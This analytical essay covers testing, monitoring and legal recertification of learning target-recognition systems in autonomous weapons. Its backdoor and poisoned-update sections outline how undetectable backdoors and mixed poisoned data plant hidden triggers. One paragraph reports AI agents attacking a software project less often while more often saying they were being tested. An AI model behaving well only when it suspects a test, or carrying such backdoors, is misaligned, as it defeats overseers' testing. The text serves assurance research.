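Doubt also accumulates with each weekly update. An assessor who starts with 5% doubt about the original version and adds 5% for each update can guarantee only 45% confidence after ten updates that the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters still holds. The weekly trials restore little of that confidence, because a version that fails at twice the limit would still get through 1,000 trials without a failure 82% of the time.

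### What could justify "no worse"

The method therefore depends on $c$. Salako and colleagues describe several ways to justify its value. If engineers have removed known defects and changed nothing else, the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they have added an independent safety monitor that can only stop the system from acting, the new system should fail only where the old one did, so confidence can be very high.

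Retraining a recogniser isn't much like either of these. The engineers aim to fix one defect, the failure to recognise disguised tanks, but they can't confine the change to it, and in the earlier example the retrained recogniser began to mistake a truck for a tank. The best available ground for trusting an update is probably a track record of updates made in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule that if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this rule, it would take 18 updates in a row that made nothing worse to justify 95% confidence in the next one. Confirming that all 18 made nothing worse would itself take a great many trials.

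A comparison of outputs offers a way to lean less on belief. If the new version fails on some image, then either the old version failed on it too or the two versions gave different answers. So

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

where $d$ is the probability that the new version is wrong and disagrees with the old one. Testers can run both versions on 30,000 fresh images without labelling them, and have people check only the disagreements. If none of these is a new error, $d$ is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Combined with the old version's trials, this limits the new failure rate to 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. If the versions disagree as often as the 8-bit conversion that Rane measured, about 4% of the time, people would have to check some 1,200 images, which is a few hours' work. This seems a better use of a hurried week than another 1,000 field trials, but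 it still needs a fair sample of what the weapon will see.

### Trials that resemble use

Every number given so far assumes that the test cases are statistically representative of operational use. Littlewood and Strigini state this requirement and add that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

A small departure can overwhelm the result. Suppose the recogniser fails once in 10,000 encounters of the kinds that testers tried, but 1% of encounters in use are of a kind they did not, such as buses with boarded-up windows, and it fails on 20% of those. The overall failure rate is

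$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 0.0021$$

or 21 times the tested figure. More trials of the old kind would not reveal this. In fact, if nothing is known about how the weapon handles the untested kind, a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters belong to it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to use evidence from before such a change to assess safety after it. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer with the same software. Weather and traffic data suggest that difficult situations will fall from 14% of the total to 9%, so the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. If the car completes 200 scenarios without failure in the new season, counting 1,000 failure-free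 scenarios from the old season raises the guaranteed confidence that it meets its target from 84.4% to 89.9%. About 120 more scenarios in the new season would have the same effect, and adding more old ones eventually makes almost no difference. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

For a weapon, the opposite belief would usually be needed. An army moves its drones to a new front or keeps using them as the enemy adapts, and either change is more likely to make recognition harder than easier. Unlike the weather, an enemy also responds to the weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that a recogniser fails on tanks covered in tyres will cover more tanks in tyres, which raises the share of difficult encounters. Similarly, KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents did not indicate how often it would lose to one trained to beat it.

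Assessors can at least check for some mismatches. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith, Martinez and colleagues recommend that an independent team compare the training and test data with data sampled from where the system will operate. They concede that predicting how an environment may change is difficult and still a research problem. For the recogniser, the obvious sample would be recent footage from the front, but it would go out of date quickly.

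### Gaps between test points

Engineers test an aircraft at a few speeds and assume that its performance changes smoothly in between, except near known trouble spots such as the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this assumption fails for machine learning. Small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, no theory predicts where, and the places where this happens can be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

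The toy recogniser hides the problem because its score is a weighted sum. If a bus scores below 2 with none of its windows covered and again with all of them covered, and the signals change evenly in between, every score in between is also below 2. But two ReLUs are enough to break this. Let $x$ be the share of windows covered, and let part of a network compute

$$s(x) = 6\,\big[\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5)\big]$$

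The result is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1, but 3 when half the windows are covered. A tester who tried only the two extremes would have no reason to suspect the peak between them. A large network can have a vast number of such peaks, many far narrower.

The department concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, using searches in which each result guides the choice of the next test. It also suggests formal proof for some components. Searching is a good way to find faults, but the formula for clean trials doesn't apply to its results because the tests aren't a random sample. If a search finds no faults, an assessor can't calculate a failure rate from it and learns only that a certain amount of searching found none. An assessor needs both random tests and searches, and should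 report their results separately.

According to the guidebook, some systems will keep learning or be continually retrained after deployment. Fixed test configurations are therefore "a thing of the past", and evaluators have to draw conclusions about versions that nobody has tested. The guidebook recommends that testing continue after fielding, and that testers look for gradual or sudden changes in performance. After a deliberate change to the model, they may have to validate the data and the model again. Programmes should also keep test teams and equipment that they would once have given up, and retain test data from the whole of development. That data would be useful for the conservative methods above, but the guidebook does not give a rule for how much an old result should count after an update.

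It is guidance for test teams, not a binding requirement. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that formally approved policy is not yet available.

### Backdoors

Random trials measure failures that happen by chance. They would probably miss a backdoor, because its secret trigger may never occur in ordinary scenery. A recogniser that fails once in 10,000 normal encounters, but fails whenever the trigger appears, would pass a properly run test. The one-in-10,000 failure rate would be correct for normal encounters, but it would not apply if an enemy painted the trigger on a tank to hide it.

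Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical search can find a backdoor's triggers. One of their results applies to testers who can run a network but not look inside it. A malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model by using a digital signature scheme, the same tool that protects a weapon's weight files. The altered model checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature, and changes its output if it does. The holder of the secret key can make such inputs, but anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

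This result assumes that signatures cannot be forged and that testers have realistic computing power and see only the network's outputs. An inspector who can examine the network's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

Their other main result rules out that last possibility for a narrower class of models. In random-feature learning, the early weights are random numbers that training never adjusts, and training fits only the final layer. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor by drawing those numbers from a secretly skewed source, without tampering with the data or the training procedure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover the usual kind of image recogniser, in which training adjusts every layer, so it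 does not show that every backdoor is invisible to inspection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through bad training data belong in a different category.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without learning whether the model had one. The user avoids asking the model about a suspicious input directly. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model gives 0 instead of 21 when the input is 7. The user picks a random number, say 100, and asks for the answers at 107 and 100. These are 321 and 300, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. This works because the developer can't plant triggers at all the points the user might choose without making the model visibly bad.

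The method works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern, and the paper proves its results for a few such kinds, including linear functions and polynomials. No one knows such a pattern for pictures of buses. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a bus doesn't produce a picture whose label anyone can calculate. For a vehicle recogniser, the result mainly suggests that research on removal may succeed where detection can't.

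### Poisoned updates

Even an honest weapon developer may receive bad data. Smith and colleagues list the data used to update a model among the things an attacker could modify. As a precaution, the developer could train a copy of the network on each new batch of data by itself, examine the result and reject the batch if anything looks wrong.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that this precaution can fail. Poisoned data can have almost no effect alone but create a backdoor once someone adds clean data of a similar kind. Most of the experiments used small language models, but one used a small classifier of handwritten digits. When trained without the clean contrasting examples, the classifier gave the attacker's answer for 9.8% of test digits that carried the trigger. When those examples were added to the same poisoned ones, the figure rose to 60.5%. The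 classifier almost never gave that answer wrongly for digits without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears with a certain kind of task, and the network tends to associate the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Adding unrelated data weakened the effect but did not always remove it.

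This is a problem for replay, which otherwise looked like the best way to update a recogniser. Its stored pictures are clean and show the same kinds of vehicle, so they could supply the contrast that a poisoned batch needs to cause harm. The evidence does not show that this would happen in a real recogniser, because Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned data themselves and the digit classifier is tiny. They also found cases where poisoned data worked without any clean data, so the harm does not always depend on mixing. Still, the result is a good reason to judge the network after the complete training run, rather than accept a batch because it was harmless in isolation. Clarke and colleagues propose removing features that identify each example's source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

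### Systems that behave differently in tests

A trial is also misleading if the system can detect that it is being tested. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from replaying a scenario in which an AI agent had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. The finding concerns language-model agents, which can reason in words about their situation, and is not evidence about any fielded weapon.

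A vehicle recogniser can respond to the signs of a test without any such reasoning. If every tank in the training photographs stood on the gravel of one proving ground, the network may have learned to treat gravel as evidence of a tank. It would then do well in trials on that proving ground and worse on a muddy road, though nobody intended this. Testers can check for this by photographing the same vehicles on and off the proving ground and comparing the scores. They should also hold some unannounced trials at places the developer has never used.

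## Monitoring and limiting a weapon in operation

Tests before approval can't cover everything an enemy does afterwards. A runtime monitor keeps gathering evidence once the weapon is in service. It is a separate component that watches the system and raises an alarm or takes over when the system crosses a limit.

A monitor measures something, compares the result with a threshold and triggers a response. For the vehicle recogniser, it could measure the incoming images, the internal activity they produce or the outputs. If the recogniser labels one vehicle "tank", "bus" and "tank" in three successive video frames, at least one label is wrong, and the monitor can detect this without identifying which. If the share of vehicles labelled as tanks jumps from 2% to 20%, either the recogniser has gone wrong or the enemy has brought up an armoured column. The error rate would be the most direct measurement,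 but somebody has to find out which labels were right before it can be calculated.

### Unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each image by how closely it resembles familiar ones, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure what share of unfamiliar images it also accepts.

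With this threshold, most alarms may be false. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them of an unfamiliar kind. The detector flags 7 of those 10 but also about 50 ordinary vehicles, so only about one alarm in eight is justified.

Many detectors reuse the scores that the network gives each class. The scores for tank, truck and bus might be 9, 5 and 4 for one image, and 3, −1 and −2 for another. The highest score, called the level, is much lower for the second image. The sharpness, which is the highest score minus the average, is 3 for both. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives identical probabilities for the two images. A detector based on softmax therefore can't distinguish the second image, which matches no class well, from the first. A detector based on level can, but it could accept an image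 that matches all three classes equally strongly.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images, using networks that match pictures with text. Every detector accepted at least 89% of unfamiliar images on its worst set. When the familiar images were of birds, a softmax detector accepted 23% of unfamiliar ones and a level detector accepted 2%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the softmax detector did better. On satellite images it was close to guessing.

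Replacing the underlying network also changed which of five detectors did best in 7 of 13 comparisons, so updating the recogniser could make an unchanged monitor less effective. De la Jara and colleagues recommend checking the detector again whenever the network or the familiar images change. They also built a combined detector, which accepts an image only if its original score, its level and its sharpness are all normal for familiar images. This reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.6% to 30.5% for one detector and from 38.1% to 28.8% for another. The networks in these tests were not trained for the particular task, so a detector fitted to a dedicated vehicle recogniser might do better. No comparable results for a target recogniser seem to be public.

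Better tuning may not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure uncertainty, but a network can be uncertain about an ordinary truck half hidden by a wall and confident about a vehicle it has never seen. Others measure how far an image's internal representation lies from familiar ones. In the toy recogniser, an excavator on tracks with its arm stretched out might produce 0.9 for tubes, 0.7 for tracks and 0.1 for windows, the same values as a tank. A detector that uses only those three numbers could not tell the two apart. According to the paper, larger models and more data do not remove such errors.

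An alarm also reveals little about its cause. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated familiar small photographs from unfamiliar inputs well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily. A weapon's monitor might react the same way to fog and to a new enemy disguise, although fog calls for waiting and a new disguise calls for a new assessment.

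The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a label is right, because an update can raise the score of an ordinary truck in an ordinary picture above the threshold.

### A rising error rate

If correct answers are available, a monitor can test whether the recogniser is making more mistakes than it used to. Suppose the approved version mislabels 1% of vehicles, and its users want an alarm if this rises to 5%. The statistician Abraham Wald devised an efficient test for such questions in the 1940s. It keeps a running total and adds a number after each case, according to how much better the 5% rate explains the result than the 1% rate does:

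$$\text{wrong label: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} = +1.609 \qquad \text{right label: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} = -0.041$$

The users also choose how often the test may be wrong. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real rise, the test stops when the total reaches either

$$+\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = +2.944 \quad \text{or} \quad -2.944$$

The test raises an alarm if the running total reaches the upper limit, and concludes that the error rate is still 1% if the total reaches the lower limit. Two mistakes in quick succession bring the total to 3.2 and set off the alarm. A run of 72 correct labels from the start brings it to −2.97, which ends the test without an alarm.

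The average length follows from the average step. If the error rate really is 5%, each case adds 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041, or about 0.0413. The total ends near +2.944 in 95% of tests and near −2.944 in the other 5%, so its average final value is 2.65. The test therefore needs about

$$\frac{2.65}{0.0413} \approx 64 \text{ cases}$$

on average. (This is an approximation, because a mistake usually carries the total some way past the limit.) If the rate is still 1%, the average is about 107. A test with a fixed number of cases would need about 180 to be equally reliable.

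For continuous monitoring, the test restarts each time it finds no rise, and it gives a false alarm about once in 2,100 cases. Rises in smaller error rates take far more cases to detect. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 takes about 6,500 cases on average, which is still fewer than the 30,000 error-free trials needed to establish the lower rate before fielding.

Each of the 64 cases needs a known correct answer, which is seldom available for a weapon's attacks. An expendable drone destroys its camera when it hits the target, and its last pictures are the ones the recogniser may have misread. Confirmation has to come from another drone, from soldiers who later reach the place or from reports on the ground. If it arrives for one attack in 20, 64 confirmed cases require 1,280 attacks. At an error rate of 5%, 64 of the 1,280 attacks would have been mistaken. A force can reach 64 cases sooner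 by pooling reports from many weapons, but if the weapons learn online, those reports come from many different networks.

The confirmed cases may also be a biased sample. Suppose the error rate has risen to 5%, and observers confirm one in ten correct attacks but only one in 50 mistaken ones, because a burnt-out tank is easy to identify. Out of 10,000 attacks, they confirm 950 correct ones and 10 mistakes. The error rate among confirmed cases is then 1.04%, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Tanks that the recogniser failed to label are even less likely to appear in the monitor's data, since probably nobody will go back and look for them.

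The weapon can always be checked against known answers if it carries labelled photographs that it never trains on and runs them through its current network at intervals. Applying Wald's test to the results would take seconds and could reveal that online learning had damaged the network's ability to recognise buses. Because the set of photographs is fixed, the test would miss a change in the enemy's vehicles.

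### After an alarm

The weapon's designers have to decide in advance whether an alarm hands the decision to a person, switches the weapon to its last approved version, or stops it from attacking.

Handing control to a person requires a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. An older edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, did not allow those on unmanned platforms to start selecting other targets if they lost contact. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so losing the link does not stop its attacks, but it does cut off the person who might have responded to an alarm. Designers could make the weapon stop attacking when it loses the link, but this would give the enemy a strong reason to jam it.

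Lost communications also cut off reports about earlier attacks. The monitor has to treat unreported results as unknown. If it counted every missing report as a correct label, 72 attacks without a report would be enough for Wald's test to indicate that nothing had gone wrong.

A weapon that carries a signed copy of an approved version can revert to it without a communications link. It has to replace the weights, restore the running statistics and clear any stored memory. Reverting also conflicts with the version counter that stops anyone from reinstalling an old network with a known fault, so the developer has to mark one earlier version as a permitted fallback.

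How much reverting to the approved version helps depends on what caused the alarm. After the hasty update that gave the truck a score of 2.02, reverting would bring the score back to 1.0, but the weapon would again miss disguised tanks. If tyres on tanks caused the alarm, reverting would not help, because the approved version has the same weakness.

Stopping is the safest response to doubt about a target, and it is easier for a weapon than for an aircraft, because a drone can break off an attack while an aircraft has to keep flying. But a system that protects a ship against missiles leaves the ship exposed when it stops. An enemy who discovers what triggers the detector could also paint its vehicles in strange patterns to keep the weapon from firing. Commanders would then be tempted to loosen the detector's threshold, which would let through more of the images it was meant to catch.

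### Runtime assurance

Engineers can give a stronger guarantee when the limit concerns something simple, such as the weapon's position. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, verified backup. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

Take a drone that must not leave a marked area. It flies at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

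$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 5} = 90 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The monitor checks its position twice a second, during which the drone can travel 15 metres, and the position may be wrong by 10 metres. The backup therefore has to take over when the measured distance to the boundary falls to 115 metres. The proof that the drone stays inside concerns the monitor, the backup and the brakes. It makes no assumption about the network, whose weights can change after every image without affecting the result. No other form of assurance copes so easily with online learning.

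The guarantee relies on the measured position being accurate. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the drone can leave the area without the monitor detecting it. The learning software must also be unable to alter the monitor or the backup.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), separate from its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, recommends runtime assurance, which it describes as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software with authority to steer the system into a fail-safe condition. Responses range from alerts to recovery manoeuvres and safe shutdown. The main purpose of runtime assurance is to protect people and equipment during tests, so that testers can try riskier situations, but monitoring can continue after deployment.

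Online learning, which the guidebook calls dynamic learning, is "not yet widespread" in autonomous systems. If a system learns in use, test results describe it only as it was when tested. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. The guidebook also warns that a system may forget rare but important situations if most of its missions are alike.

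The Department of Defense lists runtime assurance among the remedies for such systems, on the grounds that it can detect and respond to anomalies. This is plausible when a vehicle drives into a ditch, but much less so when it has stopped recognising ambulances without any obvious sign. The guidebook acknowledges part of the difficulty, calling it "a significant challenge" to define a safety boundary that depends on many quantities at once and to check it in real time. The monitor also uses computing power and must itself be verified.

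### NASA's learning F-15

Two decades ago, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tried these ideas in a heavily modified F-15 fighter with extra control surfaces near the front and no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. The networks learned how to fly so that they could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft, and they had no role in selecting targets.

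Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* reports on the first flights with online learning, in 2003. The network learned in the air, and its outputs were recorded and sent to the ground but did not affect the controls. Engineers had mistakenly trained another, fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They deliberately left the error in place, which tested the learning system. It produced corrections to the wrong data, in one case of more than 50%. Simulations then suggested that using the corrections would have made the aircraft easier to control in pitch (nose up and down). Running a learning system without letting it control anything is a sensible first step for a weapon too, because evaluators can compare its proposals with those of the approved version before anyone relies on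 them.

In 2006 the networks did influence the controls. Three of them adjusted the commands for roll, pitch and yaw. Their learning rule was roughly

$$\Delta W = -G\,\big(e\,B + L\,|e|\,W\big)\,\Delta t$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $B$ for the network's inputs and $e$ for an error signal based on the difference between how the aircraft moved and how it should have moved. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and the term with $L$ keeps the weights from growing too large. The system repeated this step 80 times a second. It always had a target to learn from, because engineers had specified the desired response to each movement of the stick. A weapon that identifies vehicles has no comparable signal.

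NASA set upper and lower limits on the networks' weights and used dead zones so that the networks would not keep adapting to small errors. If the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, altitudes, angles or accelerations, the system reverted to conventional control software. Ground staff watched the weights on a screen, and the pilot could switch the networks off.

The first version of the automatic safeguard was not good enough. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a test in which engineers inserted a fault that made a network command a sudden, sustained pitch-up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, six times normal gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. With a similar fault in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not react.

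The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It let commands change quickly within a narrow window, but the window could move only slowly. If a command kept pushing against the edge of the window, the limiter stopped the learning and, within about a quarter of a second, returned control to the conventional software. With this limiter, the pitch fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. Any monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

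The flights simulated two kinds of damage, reduced stability and a stuck tail surface. Two pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with the networks on and off. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots' ratings were mixed. The networks usually helped with reduced stability, though the second pilot found sideways control worse. The limiter did not interfere with normal flying but disengaged the system a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

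In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that the learning system improved pitch response with the tail surface stuck but brought no consistent improvement overall. In two of three formation tests, the second pilot experienced a side-to-side rolling oscillation and rated precise sideways control at 7, on a scale where 10 is worst. Analysis traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. A different weight in the roll network could have corrected it, but the rolling errors fell inside the dead zone, a safeguard against learning too much, so the network never learned from them.

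The pilots were also learning. The first pilot initially rated the stuck surface 6 for large corrections with the networks off, but rated it 3 on a later flight. This makes it hard to say how much the networks contributed. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes later improvements to the approach.

The project is good evidence that engineers can contain online learning in a fighter aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the learning made the aircraft better to fly. It offers little reassurance about targeting, because limits on flight, like the X-62A's safety trips, do not detect when a bus has been mislabelled. NASA could also hand the whole task to conventional software, but a vehicle recogniser has no simple, verified substitute.

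### Limits a monitor can enforce

A monitor needs only a position, a clock and a counter to enforce limits on where, for how long and how many times a weapon attacks. These limits reduce the harm that any change in the network can cause. If each of 100 weapons can attack at most twice, they cannot make more than 200 mistaken attacks in total, however bad an update is.

Limiting the area where a weapon operates can matter more than improving its recogniser. Suppose an approved recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it meets 5,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of such mistakes is five. If an update raises its error rate tenfold but the weapon stays in an area with only 50 civilian vehicles, the expected number is 0.5. The monitor enforces the boundary, but people have to judge beforehand who is inside it. That judgement can become wrong within an hour if a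 convoy of refugees arrives, so there is good reason to combine a limit on area with a short limit on time.

To enforce a rule such as "do not attack a civilian bus", a monitor would need a recogniser of its own, because nobody can define a bus in pixels. That recogniser would have the same problems as the weapon's. The monitor would also need one to check whether a soldier is surrendering or whether a van is being used as an ambulance.

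A second recogniser can still help if it fails on different vehicles. But two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to share many mistakes, like the separately written programs in Butler and Finelli's account. If the second misidentifies half the buses that the first does, the monitor only halves the error rate. Using a different sensor for the second, such as a heat camera, might reduce the number of shared mistakes, though both could still misidentify a bus with a warm engine and a pipe on its roof. Testers would have to measure how often the two fail together, and measure it again after an update to either one.

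## Legal review and recertification after a change

When a monitor raises an alarm or engineers install new weights, somebody has to decide whether the weapon's approval, including its legal approval, still holds. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

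The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. These rules bind people, so a reviewer asks whether commanders and operators could obey them while using the weapon. For the vehicle recogniser, the answer depends on how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks and on where the army plans to use it.

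A reviewer might approve a learning weapon only for areas with few civilian vehicles. If an update made the weapon ten times as likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target, it could encounter only a tenth as many civilian vehicles for the expected number of mistaken attacks to stay the same. Whether an update matters legally therefore depends on the conditions of use as well as on the network.

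Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote on its blog in 2019 that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, but that it knew of formal review mechanisms in fewer than 20. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, are not parties to the protocol. The ICRC calls reviews a common-sense measure for such states, and the United States conducts them as a matter of policy.

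### Learning after activation

In the ICRC's view, a weapon that has already passed a review needs a new one if a modification alters its functions. Software is easy to modify, so such reviews may be needed often. But if a system learns from its surroundings after activation, a review conducted beforehand "would become invalid upon its deployment", according to the blog.

The reasoning is that a review depends on foreseeing a weapon's effects, notably through testing. If the weapon then changes how it functions, the test results no longer describe it. This argument covers any learned change in how a weapon functions, so it could arguably apply to a recogniser whose weights are frozen but whose running statistics keep adjusting.

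"Invalid" seems too strong as a general rule. The networks in NASA's F-15 learned in flight within fixed limits on their weights, and a reviewer could have assessed those limits instead of any particular set of weights. A proof covering a whole region of weights could serve the same purpose. But the ICRC is probably right about target recognition. Nobody can specify exactly what counts as a civilian bus, so a reviewer has no limit that would protect every bus regardless of what the weapon learned.

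A review can also go out of date when the software stays the same. The ICRC says reviewers must consider a weapon's normal or expected use. If the enemy covers its tanks in tyres, or the army moves the weapon from open country into a city, that use has changed. A rule that requires a new review only when the weapon is modified would not cover these changes.

Reviewers can't decide from measurements alone whether a legal review still holds after an update. The ICRC asks what minimum level of predictability and reliability a weapon needs, and finds that the law gives no clear answer. Engineers might show that an update raised the rate of mistaken attacks from 1 to 3 in 10,000, but no treaty sets a limit to compare that with. Someone has to choose one, preferably before anyone knows how the update performed.

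### Forbidding learning in use

The simplest response is to forbid the weapon from learning once it is in service. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), an Asser Institute paper, lists this among the safeguards others have proposed. EASA's 2024 guidance has a similar effect on civil aircraft because it does not cover online learning.

Under a ban on learning during use, nobody has to judge whether a change is significant, because any change to the weights breaks the rule. Inspectors can check compliance by comparing a hash of the installed weights with a signed hash, and no other approach can be checked as easily and exactly.

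The ban's scope is hard to define. Kwik describes online learning as a system that keeps adapting its weights to what it encounters after deployment. This definition leaves out running statistics and stored memory. A ban on every change in behaviour would close this gap, but it would also rule out methods that help a frozen network work in fog or with a dirty lens. A workable rule could forbid changes to the weights and require the developer to list, limit and record everything else that carries over from one image to the next.

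A ban on learning during missions seems to have little military downside for now, since no fielded weapon is publicly known to learn during a mission and engineers could still retrain the recogniser between missions. But the ban would also leave much of the problem unsolved, because an army could install a new network every night without breaking the rule. Kwik also objects that fixed measures such as disabling online learning tend to treat uncertainty as static, while war keeps producing situations that nobody tested.

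### A new review after a significant change

Most proposals call for a new review of a retrained version only when the change is important enough. Reviewing every version in full would be safest, but reviewers could fall behind. If a review takes three weeks and a new version arrives every week, version 4 is ready by the time they finish version 1.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft under negotiation in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), says that states should review further developments or modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This test is better than one based on the size of the edit. Raising a single weight in the toy recogniser made it classify a truck as a tank, while retraining with replay can substantially alter a network's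 internal representations and leave almost all its answers the same.

But nobody knows an update's impact until somebody tests it, so deciding whether to hold a review requires much of the evidence that the review would use. The draft does not say who gathers that evidence. The developer knows the update best but has the strongest reason to call it minor, since a new review means delay and expense. The developer should report every change, but somebody else should decide which changes are significant.

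The most useful measurement for deciding whether a change needs a full review is an independent comparison of the two versions' outputs, with people checking every disagreement. A civilian vehicle newly labelled as a tank would trigger a full review. A sharp fall in the margin by which civilian vehicles stay below the threshold would also trigger one, even if every label stayed correct. A changed hash shows only that there is something to assess, and a high drift score suggests where to look.

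Small changes can also add up. If the rule ignores any update that adds at most one mistake per 10,000 civilian vehicles, a recogniser that starts at 1 in 10,000 could reach 53 in 10,000 after a year of weekly updates, without any single update counting as significant. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that lawyers reviewed, even if testers have since passed a dozen others.

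### American rules on retesting

The United States has written down more of this process than most countries. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews for new autonomous weapons. It also keeps a rule from the first edition, in 2012, that engineers must test any change made after initial operational testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. They look in particular for new operating states and new transitions between states.

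Checking for changes in a weapon's states and transitions suits conventional software, in which the weapon might move from searching to tracking to attacking according to written rules. It works less well for a retrained recogniser, because the updated version can have exactly the same states and transitions as before and still start tracking trucks as tanks.

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 deals more directly with machine learning. It took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing, which checks how a system performs in realistic conditions (DoD, 2024). It requires a monitoring plan to identify changes in the system's design or environment that may need more testing. Because the plan includes the environment, tanks covered in tyres could prompt a retest even though the software is the same.

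The programme manager, who runs the weapon's development and purchase, has to write the criteria that trigger testing after fielding. This gives an important decision to someone who also has to deliver the weapon on time. Separate test organisations provide some balance. They must hold back test data from the developer, help detect changes in the incoming data, and support reverting to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

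Several other provisions match weaknesses exposed in tests of civilian networks. Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train each model, including any training during the tests. Evaluators must consider the effects of compressing or converting a network for different hardware. Test organisations are also to seek access to the trained weights and training data through the purchase contract. The manual also suggests differential testing, in which testers run similar versions side by side and treat any disagreement as a possible fault.

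The manual allows for systems that learn in use and change their behaviour in response to incoming data, and it asks testers to describe any unexpected behaviour that results. It doesn't set a number for how much change is too much, so each programme has to choose its own. That is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a small drone, but it makes the quality of the trigger hard to judge from outside.

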